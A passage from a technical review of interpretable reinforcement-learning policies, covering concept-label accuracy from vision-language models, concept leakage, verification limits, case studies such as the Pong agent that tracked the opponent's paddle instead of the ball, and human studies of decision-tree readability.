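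The table includes a similar comparison between two policies that use the same list of concepts and the same type of linear rule. One learned the concept values from the VLM's answers and the other from CLIP scores. The VLM version leads by 52 to 68 points in the first three tasks but by only 5 points in Coffee, where the robot has to judge things like whether a pot contains liquid.

Leaving out L_skill did less harm, but the best value of λ varied between tasks. In Coffee, completion rose from 44.0 percent with λ = 0 to 80.4 percent with λ = 1, using trees up to ten tests deep. In Cola, it fell from 95.3 percent with λ = 0.05 to 73.8 percent with λ = 0.5. Wen and colleagues suggest that a large λ can distort the concepts in easier tasks. The 80.4 percent may be too high. The figures for the other three tasks in this comparison exactly match the main results, so it probably used the same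 test episodes. A setting chosen as the best of dozens on those episodes may do worse on new ones.

The controllers learned by trial and error, but the tree was not trained by reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It learned only from the expert's choices and never received a reward, so it can't find a better order than the expert's. It was also trained only on scenes in which every earlier step had gone right, a weakness that VIPER addresses with repeated rounds of imitation. Although no person labeled an image, people supplied the skills and demonstrations and made the final decision about the concepts.

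### How good a VLM's labels are

The completion rates don't measure how often the VLM's answers were correct. Ye and colleagues could measure this because their games supply the true concept values. They ran LICORICE with the same labeling budgets but used GPT-4o's labels instead of the true ones. Rewards in the table are again percentages of the reward earned with true concept values.

| Environment (labeled images) | Reward with true labels | Reward with GPT-4o labels | Error in GPT-4o's labels | Error of the predictor trained on them |
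|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images (500) | 100% | 6% | 0.24 (mean squared error) | 0.25 (mean squared error) |
| DoorKey (300) | 99% | 83% | 30% | 31% |
| DynamicObstacles (300) | 99% | 88% | 13% | 13% |
| Boxing (3,000) | 100% | 22% | about 80% | 98% |
| Pong (5,000) | 100% | 13% | 87% | about 72% |

GPT-4o's labels were usable only in the two small grid worlds. Even in DoorKey, they led to worse results than true labels for randomly chosen images, which reached 89 percent. In Boxing and Pong, where many concepts have hundreds of possible values, most of GPT-4o's labels were wrong.

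In cart-pole, GPT-4o's labels for the pole's angle may have contained little information about which way the pole was leaning. Their mean squared error was only 0.01, but that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 radians, and the angle only ranges from −0.21 to 0.21. If angles were spread evenly over this range, a labeler that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of about 0.015. GPT-4o's errors for the two speeds were much larger, 0.31 and 0.63. It had to estimate the speeds from four images without knowing the game's physical units.

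GPT-4o answered some yes-or-no questions poorly. In DoorKey, it was wrong about whether the door was open 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, even though the instructions explained that an open door disappears from the image. It was also wrong 19 to 33 percent of the time about whether the agent could move in a given direction, perhaps because the answer depends on several objects at once.

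Using more labels didn't reliably increase the reward. In DynamicObstacles, the reward went from 27 percent with 100 labels to 93 percent with 200, then 88 percent with 300. In Boxing, it fell from 34 to 22 percent as the number of labels tripled. Additional labels can average out a VLM's random errors, but if the VLM makes the same mistake in every similar image, they only reinforce that mistake in the predictor.

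GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors. ConceptTree's results suggest that GPT-5.1's answers about household objects were good enough for three of the four tasks, but the tasks are too different to compare the two models directly. A policy can earn a high reward with many wrong concept values, as in Pong with true labels, so a designer who uses a VLM as the labeler should also check a sample of its answers for each concept.

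### Concepts as hints during training

If a VLM's labels are unreliable, one option is to use them in training without making the policy's decisions depend on them. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this through concept-driven exploration. The method addresses a common problem for robots: an arm that receives a reward only when the microwave door is open may move around at random for a very long time before that happens.

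A language model takes the task description and outputs the name of the relevant object, such as "microwave door handle". A vision-language system then produces a mask that marks the object's pixels in images from the robot's wrist camera. This mask is the only concept. The policy is a neural network that receives the plain image and is trained to reconstruct the mask from its internal values, which pushes it to represent where the object is.

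The reconstruction error L also serves as an extra reward:

total reward = task reward + w · min(L, 1),

where w is a fixed weight. The error tends to be high when the object appears in a view the network hasn't learned yet. The robot therefore earns more by looking at the object from new positions, which takes it to places where it might accomplish something. In tests of the separate parts, the average success rate was 88 percent with this reward and 44 percent without any extra reward.

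The masks were often inaccurate. Mao and colleagues compared them with the true masks by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The result was 0.91 for lifting a block and 0.66 for a light switch, but only 0.23 for the microwave, 0.17 for a cabinet and 0.007 for a knob. Their method still beat all the alternatives in every task except the cabinet. One alternative fed the mask into the policy as an additional input. When the researchers corrupted the masks until they were only 25 percent accurate, that policy's success rate fell as low as 30 percent, while their own method's stayed at 70 percent or above in every task.

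The result for the knob is puzzling, since a mask that almost never covers the knob can't give the robot much information about the knob's location. The extra reward may help by encouraging the robot to seek out new views of something. The mask scores may also not exactly reflect the quality of the masks used in training, because the researchers scored each image separately but tracked the object from the first image of each episode during training.

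The finished policy needs no VLM. On a real arm, it lifted the object in 8 of 10 attempts without further training. Because the network can use anything in the image, it can still choose the right action when a mask is wrong, but this also means that even a correct mask doesn't explain its choice. In ConceptTree, a wrong concept value can send the robot down the wrong branch, but a reader can see where that happened.

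### Trees over features without names

An agent can also learn its own features without labels or a list of concepts. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, trained ordinary networks on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. Part of each network compresses the last four screen images into 16 numbers, called Feature 1 to Feature 16. The researchers then fitted readable rules, including decision trees, that predict the network's action from these numbers.

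The method uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose a network would move left with probability 0.2 if given neither of two features, 0.6 if given only the first, 0.3 if given only the second, and 0.9 if given both. The first feature adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when the second is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The second adds 0.1 on its own and 0.3 when the first is already present, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

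The method, an extension of an earlier one called SILVER, proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the 16 Shapley values for every recorded state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions.
2. For each pair of clusters, it picks the state that lies most nearly halfway between their centers. The 9 actions of Ms. Pac-Man give 36 such boundary states, and the 18 actions of RoadRunner give 153.
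3. It asks the trained network which action it would take in each boundary state. The original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters, which becomes ambiguous with more than two actions.
4. It fits the readable rule to these states and actions.

A tree fitted to 36 borderline states can't be expected to copy a policy closely. In RoadRunner, one tree chose the same action as its network in only 54.7 percent of states, although it earned slightly more reward than the network. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic rule agreed with its network 82.9 percent of the time but earned much less reward.

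Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, drop the boundary states and fit the rule to every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes. They still compute Shapley values, but only to describe which features matter. Their method is plain distillation, without the repeated rounds that VIPER uses to collect states from the tree's own play.

This worked well in the two Atari games. For networks trained with DQN and PPO, the trees earned almost exactly 100 percent of the network's return in Ms. Pac-Man and 99 to 103 percent in RoadRunner. The comparison is meaningless for a third algorithm, because its network had learned to repeat one action. Linear regression did badly, earning almost nothing in RoadRunner. It treats the action numbers as quantities, so when the choice is between actions 2 and 6, it may output 4, which can be a different move altogether.

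The high returns are less surprising given that the 16 features come from a network that learned them in order to choose actions. The features may already encode much of the decision. For example, one could be high whenever moving left is best. A tree that tests that feature would be short and accurate, but it wouldn't explain why moving left is best.

### What a reader can check without names

Qian and colleagues trace the tree's decision in one Ms. Pac-Man state. Feature 13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81; feature 7 is 0, below 1.97; and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7.

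A reader can confirm that these values lead to action 7, list every other combination that does, and see which features the tree never tests. A program can calculate how far Feature 13 would have to fall before the action changes. The proofs described earlier for single decisions also work without feature names, because they use only the thresholds.

None of this shows whether Feature 13 responds to a ghost, a row of pellets or the score display. A person looking at the screen can't predict the tree's choice without running the network to get the 16 numbers. An engineer can't state the requirement that Ms. Pac-Man should never move toward a nearby ghost, because no feature is known to represent one. People also can't correct Feature 13 by hand, because they can't tell from the screen what its value should be. Wen and colleagues could fix a wrong choice in Heat-Bread by raising the value of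 "bread inside microwave" because they could see the bread in the microwave.

Both papers acknowledge that the Atari features lack meaning. Qian and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe the fitted rules in plain English. This can make the thresholds easier to read, but it doesn't establish what the features measure. Qian and Zhao also had people work through one of their trees, an experiment that belongs with the studies of human readers.

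Unnamed features are less likely than a list of concepts to omit information the agent needs, because training on reward favors whatever information improves its play.

The same method can produce a readable tree when its inputs have names. Qian and colleagues applied it to Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities such as speed, angle and leg contact, so a reader can interpret each test directly. The tree kept 82 percent of the PPO network's return, a smaller share than in the Atari games. For Atari, Qian and Zhao plan to use VLMs to obtain interpretable features, which would bring back the labeling errors that Ye and colleagues measured.

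## Tests of whether concept values match their names

Nobody expects Feature 13 in the Ms. Pac-Man tree to mean anything in particular. A feature called "ball visible" can mislead more easily, because a reader assumes that its value is high when a ball is in view and low otherwise. In the invented ball-seeking robot, this can fail in three ways:

- The concept predictor makes a mistake. It learned from correct labels, but it outputs 1 for a red lamp.
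- The labels are wrong. A VLM answered "no ball" whenever a box hid half of the ball, and the predictor learned to do the same.
- The value carries extra information (leakage). It is above 0.5 whenever a ball is in view, as it should be, but it is about 0.95 for a near ball and 0.7 for a distant one. A tree that tests whether "ball visible" is above 0.85 is really testing whether the ball is near.

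Comparing the predictor's output with the labels on new images will reveal the lamp. The predictor's output matches the labels for the half-hidden balls, so revealing them requires a comparison with the true state or with a careful person's answers. Both comparisons can miss leakage, because every value is correct once rounded to yes or no.

### How errors add up along a path

In BabyAI, iTRACE's least accurate yes-or-no feature agreed with its program about 97 percent of the time. If a decision follows a path with four tests, each right 97 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four tests are right in 0.97⁴ = 88.5 percent of decisions. For all four to be right in 97 percent of decisions, each test would have to be right 99.2 percent of the time.

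Within a single decision, the assumption of independence makes only a limited difference, because the share of decisions without an error is between 88 and 97 percent with or without it. At least one of the four tests fails in 4 × 3 = 12 percent of decisions if they never fail on the same image, and in 3 percent if they always fail together, for instance because the image is too dark.

The effect on the robot's actions may be smaller than this, because a wrong test can lead to a different leaf with the same action. If this happens in a third of the decisions with an error, the robot takes a wrong action 7.6 percent of the time instead of 11.5. Many wrong actions also do little harm, because the robot can correct its course at the next step. A policy trained on predicted values can also learn to compensate for consistent errors, as Ye and colleagues' Pong agent may have done.

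The effect of wrong concept values may be much larger over a whole run. If the predictor errs at random on one image in 33, the robot swerves for a moment. If it mistakes a lamp for a ball in every image of the lamp, the robot goes all the way to the lamp. The average accuracy on a set of test images can be 97 percent in both cases. Wrong actions also take the agent to unfamiliar places, where its predictor may be less accurate. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run. In a tree that also tests the previous step's values, as ConceptTree does, each wrong value can affect two decisions.

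How accurate the concept predictors must be depends on the task. When Raman and colleagues varied this accuracy, 95 percent was enough for 93 points out of 100 in MiniGrid, but not for a nearly optimal reward in Pong or the insulin simulator. More accurate predictors also made the MiniGrid policies learn faster. Mistakes like the one about the red lamp lie between the independent errors that Raman and colleagues' selection method assumes and the worst case in their lemma about an adversary.

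### Where leakage comes from

Training the concept predictor together with the part that makes the decision can encourage leakage, because it favors any information that improves the decision. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) also found leakage in a predictor that had never trained on the task. The experiment used images of handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, with all the fours and fives removed. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct value was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. It reached 69 percent accuracy, while correct concept values would have left it guessing, at 50 percent.

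This is because a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the predictor's boundary between yes and no. A nine that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher probability of being a four than a zero does, even if both probabilities are close to 0. Each image's two probabilities therefore show roughly where it lies among the others, which is enough to tell many odd digits from even ones.

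Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, and a model had to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two only. When those signs differ, the answer depends on the third number, so nobody who knows only the first two signs can be right more than 75 percent of the time. A concept bottleneck whose two parts were trained together was right more than 90 percent of the time, because the two named values also contained information about the third number. Adding an unnamed value to hold the missing information didn't solve the problem. A designer who shortens a list of concepts to make a policy easier to read may therefore make the remaining names less accurate.

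#### Whether rounding removes it

One remedy for leakage is to round every concept value to yes or no before the policy uses it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with graded values, which could only be due to leakage, and fell to about 50 percent with rounded values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) concludes that a model with rounded values can't leak if its concept predictor was trained separately from the task.

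Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic. They replaced the concepts with random cuts through the space of images, which mean nothing to people, and again used a network to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with rounded values | Accuracy with graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Even if each rounded value in this experiment encodes only the yes or no for its own concept, a hundred of them together narrow down which image the network was given. A small tree that tests four or five rounded concepts can get much less information about the image this way.

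Rounding also discards the predictor's uncertainty. A value of 0.55, for example, might be a good reason for a robot to stop and look again. *Towards learning to explain* keeps some of this information by running the predictor several times with random parts switched off and averaging the rounded outputs. Averaging the unrounded outputs instead gave higher accuracy, which the paper attributes to leakage.

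### How to measure leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues measured leakage by giving a classifier only concepts irrelevant to the task and checking whether it still did better than chance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) extends this test to the full list of concepts. It also builds on *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), which also examines whether a list of concepts is complete.

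Debole and colleagues first sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the correct answer, weakest first. They then train pairs of simple classifiers on the first concept alone, on the first two, and so on up to the full list. One classifier in each pair receives the true concept values and the other receives the predicted ones. The gap is the amount by which the predicted values do better, in terms of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. If the predicted values do worse, the gap counts as 0. The result is

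LEAK = (average gap) / (1 − average F1 score with true values).

Suppose the scores for three concepts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with true values and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with predicted values. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.133. The average score with true values is 0.667, which is 0.333 below a perfect score of 1, so LEAK is 0.133/0.333 = 0.4. This means the predicted values close 40 percent of the distance between the average score with true values and a perfect score.

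*Leakage and Interpretability* instead uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In leakage about the task, a concept value gives more information about the answer than the true concept does. In leakage between concepts, the value for "ball visible" might give more information about "wall ahead" than it should.

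Either measure would work for a policy, with the expert's action in place of the correct answer. A simulator provides the true concept values needed for the comparison. None of the policy studies described so far made this comparison, so it is unclear how much their policies depend on leakage.

### Two routes into a decision tree

The first route is a threshold on a graded value. In Wen and colleagues' tree for Fruits-Snacks, one node tests whether "cabinet door open" is above 0.29. An image with a value of 0.4 therefore counts as "open", even though the predictor assigns a higher probability to a closed door.

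In the Heat-Bread example that they corrected by hand, the robot chose the wrong skill because the value of "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the threshold of 0.578. They describe this as an underestimated concept value. But the value was above 0.5, so the predictor had correctly, if narrowly, classified the bread as inside the microwave, and rounding the value to 1 would have had the same effect as their correction. A reader who sees only the concept names on the path would blame the robot's perception, although the threshold is equally at fault.

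Odd thresholds don't prove leakage. The tree-fitting algorithm places each threshold between two values from the training images, so 0.29 may just be where the gap was. A direct test would be to round all the values, refit the tree and measure how much the completion rate drops.

The second route is the additional training objective that makes ConceptTree's concept values useful for predicting the expert's skill. If the kettle comes next, this objective favors a higher value for any concept that helps to predict "kettle", whether or not the concept applies. Increasing the objective's weight helped most in Coffee. This may be because the predictor got better at recognizing the concepts that matter, or because their values became hints about the next step. Wen and colleagues compare the weights only by completion rate, which can't distinguish between these explanations. Rounding the values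 doesn't fully prevent the problem, because training can push a doubtful value to the wrong side of 0.5.

### How accurate the labels of foundation models are

Debole and colleagues compared labels from three pre-trained models with human or otherwise known labels on three image sets: Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes with simple objects), CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and CUB (photographs of birds). The models were CLIP, which Wen and colleagues also tried; Grounding DINO, which draws a box around the object that a phrase names; and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. Precision is the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model labels "yes".

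| Precision / recall | Shapes3d (42 concepts) | CelebA (39) | CUB (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The results are worst for the simplest images. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on few computer-generated scenes like these, since they surely learned what "red" and "round" mean. The poor results matter for agents because many train in simulators with similar graphics. But the models tested were fairly small, and newer ones may do much better.

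Debole and colleagues then trained concept bottlenecks on such labels and found that accurate final answers are weak evidence of accurate concepts. In Shapes3d, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, a model that learned its concepts from CLIP reached an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a model with correct labels. Its concept values scored only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other model, on a scale where guessing should give about 0.5. A score so far below guessing is hard to interpret by itself, so the comparison is more informative. The CLIP model's LEAK was 0.64, so much of its success came from information that the concepts shouldn't have contained.

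Leakage varied widely. In CelebA, where the task was to classify the person's gender, it was 0.92 for a model with labels from Grounding DINO and 0.41 for one with human labels. In CUB, it was at most 0.02 for all the models with machine-made labels and 0.10 with human labels. Human labels therefore don't prevent leakage and aren't always needed to keep it low.

All of these results come from image classification. The closest equivalent for policies is Ye and colleagues' test of GPT-4o as a labeler, which covers label accuracy and the labels' effect on reward, but not leakage.

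### Training on wrong labels

Human labels contain errors too. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 12 percent of the animal images in a standard test set have the wrong label. The paper also points out that training programs often crop images at random to add variety, which can make correct labels wrong. For example, an image keeps the label "long tail" even if the crop cuts off the bird's tail.

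To measure the effect, they flipped each concept label in the training data with a probability of 10 to 40 percent. In some cases, performance fell by 25 percent. As a remedy, they changed the training objective. For each image, the program draws a concept value at random according to the predictor's current probabilities, and adjusts the predictor toward the label only if the drawn value differs from it.

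Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort training less under this objective, but only in absolute terms. Suppose the predictor gives "ball visible" a probability of 0.9 for an image that does show a ball. Under the usual objective, a wrong label pushes the predictor with a strength of 0.9 and a correct one with a strength of 0.1. Under the new objective, these strengths fall to 0.81 and 0.01. The correct label's influence shrinks more proportionally, so the support for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

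One experiment added errors by flipping the labels for birds' attributes, with a probability that ranged from 10 percent when the human labeler had been most confident to 40 percent when the labeler had been least confident. Accuracy in identifying the species was 79.3 percent with the new objective and 73.3 percent with the usual one. Without the added errors, accuracy was 80.0 percent with the new objective and 75.3 percent with the usual one.

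The resulting predictor also appears to be less overconfident. When the researchers covered the bird in one photograph, the usual predictor gave "white underparts" a value of 0.01, while the new one gave 0.53. A value near 0.5 would help a robot with a blocked camera, but only if its decision tree handles such values as a separate case instead of rounding 0.53 to "yes" and treating the concept as present.

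These experiments also used image classifiers and random flips, so they don't show that the method would help with a VLM that misjudges every half-hidden ball.

### What a proof about concepts leaves open

The invented robot's tree provably never outputs a forward move when "wall ahead" is 1. But if "wall ahead" is 0 for a white wall in bright sunlight, the robot drives into the wall even though the proof is correct.

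The property that an engineer actually wants is that for every image x that shows a wall ahead,

f(g(x)) ≠ "move forward",

where g is the concept predictor and f is the tree. The proof about the tree covers this only if g outputs 1 for every such image. To prove that as well, a verifier would need a mathematical description of all the images that show a wall, and nobody knows how to write one in terms of pixel values. If somebody could, the robot would hardly need a learned predictor.

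#### Proofs for small changes to an image

A verifier can work with a smaller set, such as all images that differ from one photograph by at most a fixed amount in each pixel. Marzari and colleagues survey some verifiers that can do this for networks that process images, and they consider the approach well suited to noise in perception.

The remaining step is simple with a tree. Suppose the tool shows that "wall ahead" stays between 0.62 and 0.81 for all the images in the set. If the tree's threshold is 0.5, the noise can't change the test's outcome. If the threshold is 0.7, it might, and the verifier has to check the leaves on both branches. The result covers noise around one photograph, but not a wall of a different color. Marzari and colleagues also describe faster methods that estimate how likely an unsafe action is within such a set, but these give a weaker guarantee. Their survey doesn't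 cover concept predictors combined with trees.

#### Limits on the size of the error

For a numerical concept, an engineer can build a margin of error into the proof. For example, if a robot must not drive forward when a wall is less than 0.3 meters away, and its distance estimate is never off by more than 0.05 meters, then the estimate is always below 0.35 meters when a wall is too close. The engineer only has to check that no leaf with the action "forward" includes estimates below 0.35 meters, which takes no longer than the original proof.

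The 0.05-meter margin is hard to justify. If 3,000 independent test images contain no larger error, one can be 95 percent confident that such errors occur in less than about 0.1 percent of similar images. At ten images per second, that rate still allows an error every 100 seconds. The estimate also applies only to images like those in the test, and a mistake by the policy may soon lead to different images. A margin cannot be added to a yes-or-no concept, because any error reverses the value.

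#### Rules that concept values must obey

A third option is to write down rules for how the concepts relate to one another and check whether the predictor's output follows them. This would be easy with Wen and colleagues' lists, where "pot empty" and "pot contains liquid" can't both be true, and "bread inside microwave" implies "object inside microwave". If the predicted values for an image break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, and the check requires no labels. It could also be run on the VLM's answers before training and on the robot's concept values while it works.

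Wen and colleagues don't report such a check, so it is unknown how many errors it would find. The check can't find errors that are consistent with the rules. For example, if the predictor mistakes an empty pot with a dark bottom for a pot of coffee, it will probably output both "contains liquid" and "not empty", which are consistent with each other.

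## Case reports and studies with people

If the concept values are right and the tree is short, a person should be able to read the policy and, for instance, find and repair a mistake. Researchers have described individual mistakes they found this way, and a few have tested whether other people can work with a tree.

### A Pong player that ignored the ball

Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots agents choose their moves with a decision tree whose inputs are the objects on the screen and the relations between them. In Pong, the agents trained without human guidance averaged 17.2 points, more than a human player's 14.6, so no problem was apparent from their score.

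Delfosse and colleagues then followed the tree's path in one state of the game. The agent chose its move by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. To find out why this worked, they let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6 percent, because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. The opponent's paddle may even have been more reliable to track than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

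To check this diagnosis, Delfosse and colleagues tested the trained agents in a version of Pong where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, which in ordinary Pong means losing by about 21 points. Neural networks that play from the screen image failed in the same way, as described in the first section, so the tree had revealed a weakness that other agents shared. The agents had never encountered an invisible opponent in training, and this alone might have confused them. To avoid this problem, the researchers also built a version where the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height no longer indicates the ball's. They describe the drop in scores in detail only for the invisible opponent.

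For the repair, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents could play against the invisible opponent as well as in ordinary Pong. They won with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. Their average score in ordinary Pong was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the repair, with a spread of almost 2 points in each case, so neither the defect nor the repair could be detected from that score alone. These agents also lost some other inputs, such as colors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent.

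Deleting an object is a crude remedy, because in many games a good player needs to watch the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues seem to have achieved the same effect without removing anything, by giving an agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. They wanted to make early successes more frequent, and an untrained agent did hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

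They report a related problem in the game Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to free her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. With an additional reward for moving toward the joey, the agents completed the level. A decision tree was hardly necessary to find this problem, since anyone watching can see that the kangaroo isn't climbing. Watching would have been much less useful in Pong, where an agent that follows the opponent's paddle moves almost exactly like one that follows the ball.

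### The bread in the microwave

In the Heat-Bread task of Wen and colleagues, a robot arm warms bread in a microwave. In one scene the bread was already inside and the robot should have closed the microwave, but the tree's output was "open the microwave". The value of "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578, so the decision followed the branch for bread that is still outside. When Wen and colleagues set this value to 1, left the others unchanged, and ran the tree again, it returned "close the microwave".

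The tree for this task receives 22 values, 11 for the current step and 11 for the previous one. Wen and colleagues use the structure of the tree to find the one to correct:

1. They start from the skill the robot should have chosen and find every leaf that selects it.
2. They compare the path to each of these leaves with the path the decision actually took, and pick the one that stays with it the longest.
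3. The last test that the two paths share is where they separate. The concept in this test is the candidate for correction.
4. They move its value to the side of the threshold that matches the scene and run the tree again.

Suppose the invented robot from the first section sees the ball and drives forward when it should have turned right. The tree's paths to these two actions both begin with "ball visible" and separate at "wall ahead", so the method selects "wall ahead". If there is a wall in front of the robot, the concept predictor missed it, and correcting the value is the right fix. If there is no wall, the value was correct, and the error is in the tree or in the person's idea of what the robot should have done. The method selects a concept in either case, so someone still has to check that concept's value against the scene.

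The method also requires knowing the right skill in advance, which in these experiments came from the expert's fixed sequence. Someone using the robot at home would have to notice the mistake and know which skill the robot should have used instead.

The correction also applies to only one decision. If the camera takes a similar picture later, the predictor will probably output about 0.555 again, and the robot will make the same mistake. A lasting fix would require a different threshold or a better predictor. In Pong, by contrast, changing the inputs produced a new policy.

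Wen and colleagues give one more example for each of their other three tasks. In Fruits-Snacks, the robot was about to open a cabinet that was already open, when it should have put a box inside. The value of "cabinet door open" was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.29. This was plainly a perception error, whereas the threshold partly caused the microwave error described earlier. The same correction procedure worked in both cases, but preventing further mistakes would require changing a different part of the system in each.

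### How often such repairs work

All four published corrections succeeded. Wen and colleagues don't report how many wrong decisions they examined or how many of them a single correction would have fixed. Their tree completed an average of only 37 percent of the steps in Coffee before its first mistake, so there must have been many errors, and they show one. A single correction is also not enough when two values on the way to the right leaf are wrong, because the second still leads to the wrong leaf.

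Delfosse and colleagues likewise don't report how many paths they read before noticing the reliance on the opponent's paddle, or whether they looked for similar shortcuts in the other games and found none. The Pong case is still the stronger of the two, because they tested the diagnosis with an experiment that could have refuted it. In the microwave case, the evidence is a single decision that became correct after a change chosen to correct it.

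In both cases, the people who found the error had built the system. Delfosse and colleagues describe domain experts guiding the agent, but they simulated this guidance themselves by removing the concepts they considered unimportant. The cases show that someone reading such a policy can find an error in it and correct it. Studies with people who had no part in the design are needed to test whether a technician or a customer could do the same.

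### Calculating a policy's action by hand

Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants an online questionnaire. Each worked with three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, they received five states and had to work out what the agent would do. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured how long they took.

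Participants rated both the tree and the rule list as significantly more usable and interpretable than the network. The effect was large. The published test statistic, F(2, 28) = 19.12, implies that the type of policy accounts for about 58 percent of the variation in ratings, after adjusting for some people giving higher ratings overall. Participants also finished significantly faster with the tree and the rule list. Their times put the policies in a similar order, and the published result corresponds to 0.87 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order for everyone).

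Silva and colleagues simplified the weights of the network in this comparison so that participants could do the arithmetic without too much frustration. When participants saw the full network at the end, they consistently said that they would have given up. The study therefore probably understates the difference in effort. However, Silva and colleagues report no accuracy for the predictions, so it is unclear whether the faster answers were also correct.

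Paleja and colleagues measured how accurately 34 participants could calculate the output of policies for driving a car, either on the multi-lane ring or on the simulated stretch of Interstate 94. Each participant received a control tree, a neural network, and the tree's rules written as a paragraph of text. With each, they calculated the acceleration and the lane change for three traffic situations, which gives a score from 0 to 6. They also filled in a 13-item questionnaire on interpretability.

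Participants answered more questions correctly with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They also needed less time and gave higher ratings (both p < 0.001), as they did with the paragraph. The p-values indicate that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences but don't measure their size, and Paleja and colleagues show the averages only in charts. The pattern was similar on both roads, but each participant saw only one road, so each group had well under 34 people.

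Several of the results went against the researchers' expectations or showed no difference:

- **Practice.** Paleja and colleagues expected people to improve with repetition, and to improve more with the tree than with the network. Instead, participants were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt. Tiredness may explain this, or the first situation may have been easier because it involved fewer cars. The change over time did not differ significantly between the models.
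- **A picture of the traffic.** Half of the design tested whether it helps to see the situation on the road and not only the numbers. It brought no significant gain in the ratings. Accuracy and ratings were generally slightly lower with the picture, and people took slightly longer with the tree and the paragraph, though less time with the network.
- **Tree or text.** The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or ratings.

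The last result is useful to designers because it suggests that people who have never seen a tree diagram can work from written rules. It doesn't prove that the two forms are equally good, since a study of this size can easily miss a moderate difference. The result for the picture is more surprising. Seeing the road may not help because participants can compare numbers with thresholds without knowing what the numbers mean.

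A weakness of both studies is that the tree was almost certain to win, because calculating its output by hand takes a few comparisons, while calculating a network's takes many multiplications and additions. The participants did not have to predict the agent's behavior from general knowledge of its policy, find a hidden defect like the one in Pong, or decide which concept value to correct. The studies show only that people can check a tree's individual decisions more easily than a network's on tasks with readable input variables.

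### Trust, and features without names

Qian and Zhao had people work with policies that play Atari games using 16 numbers from a neural network as input. In the first of the study's two parts, participants receive selected states and a readable policy, and work out by hand which action the agent would take. Qian and Zhao describe the study as limited to one environment and one policy.

As in the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, a participant given a tree only has to compare numbers with thresholds. A correct answer therefore shows that the participant can follow the rule, but not that they understand its inputs.

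In the second part, participants watch pairs of video clips, one of the original network playing and one of the readable policy, and rate on a five-point scale how much they trust each agent's decisions. Qian and Zhao call this a trust calibration task. Trust is well calibrated if people trust an agent more when it is more reliable. Ratings alone can't show this, because people may rate an agent highly after seeing it look competent for a few seconds. The Pong agent would probably have received high ratings too. Measuring calibration would require comparing the ratings with how often each agent fails.

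Qian and Zhao conclude that their approach substantially improves people's understanding of the agent. To support that conclusion, a study would need a comparison group that saw the agent play but didn't receive the readable policy. In the first part of the study they describe, participants work with the policy in front of them, which tests whether they can use it, not how much it improves their understanding.

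### How large a readable tree can be

A common objection to tree policies is that they become unreadable as they grow. Paleja and colleagues accept this principle, citing Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) on the cognitive limit to how complex a model can be while people still understand it. But none of the three studies compared small trees with large ones, so they don't quantify this limit.

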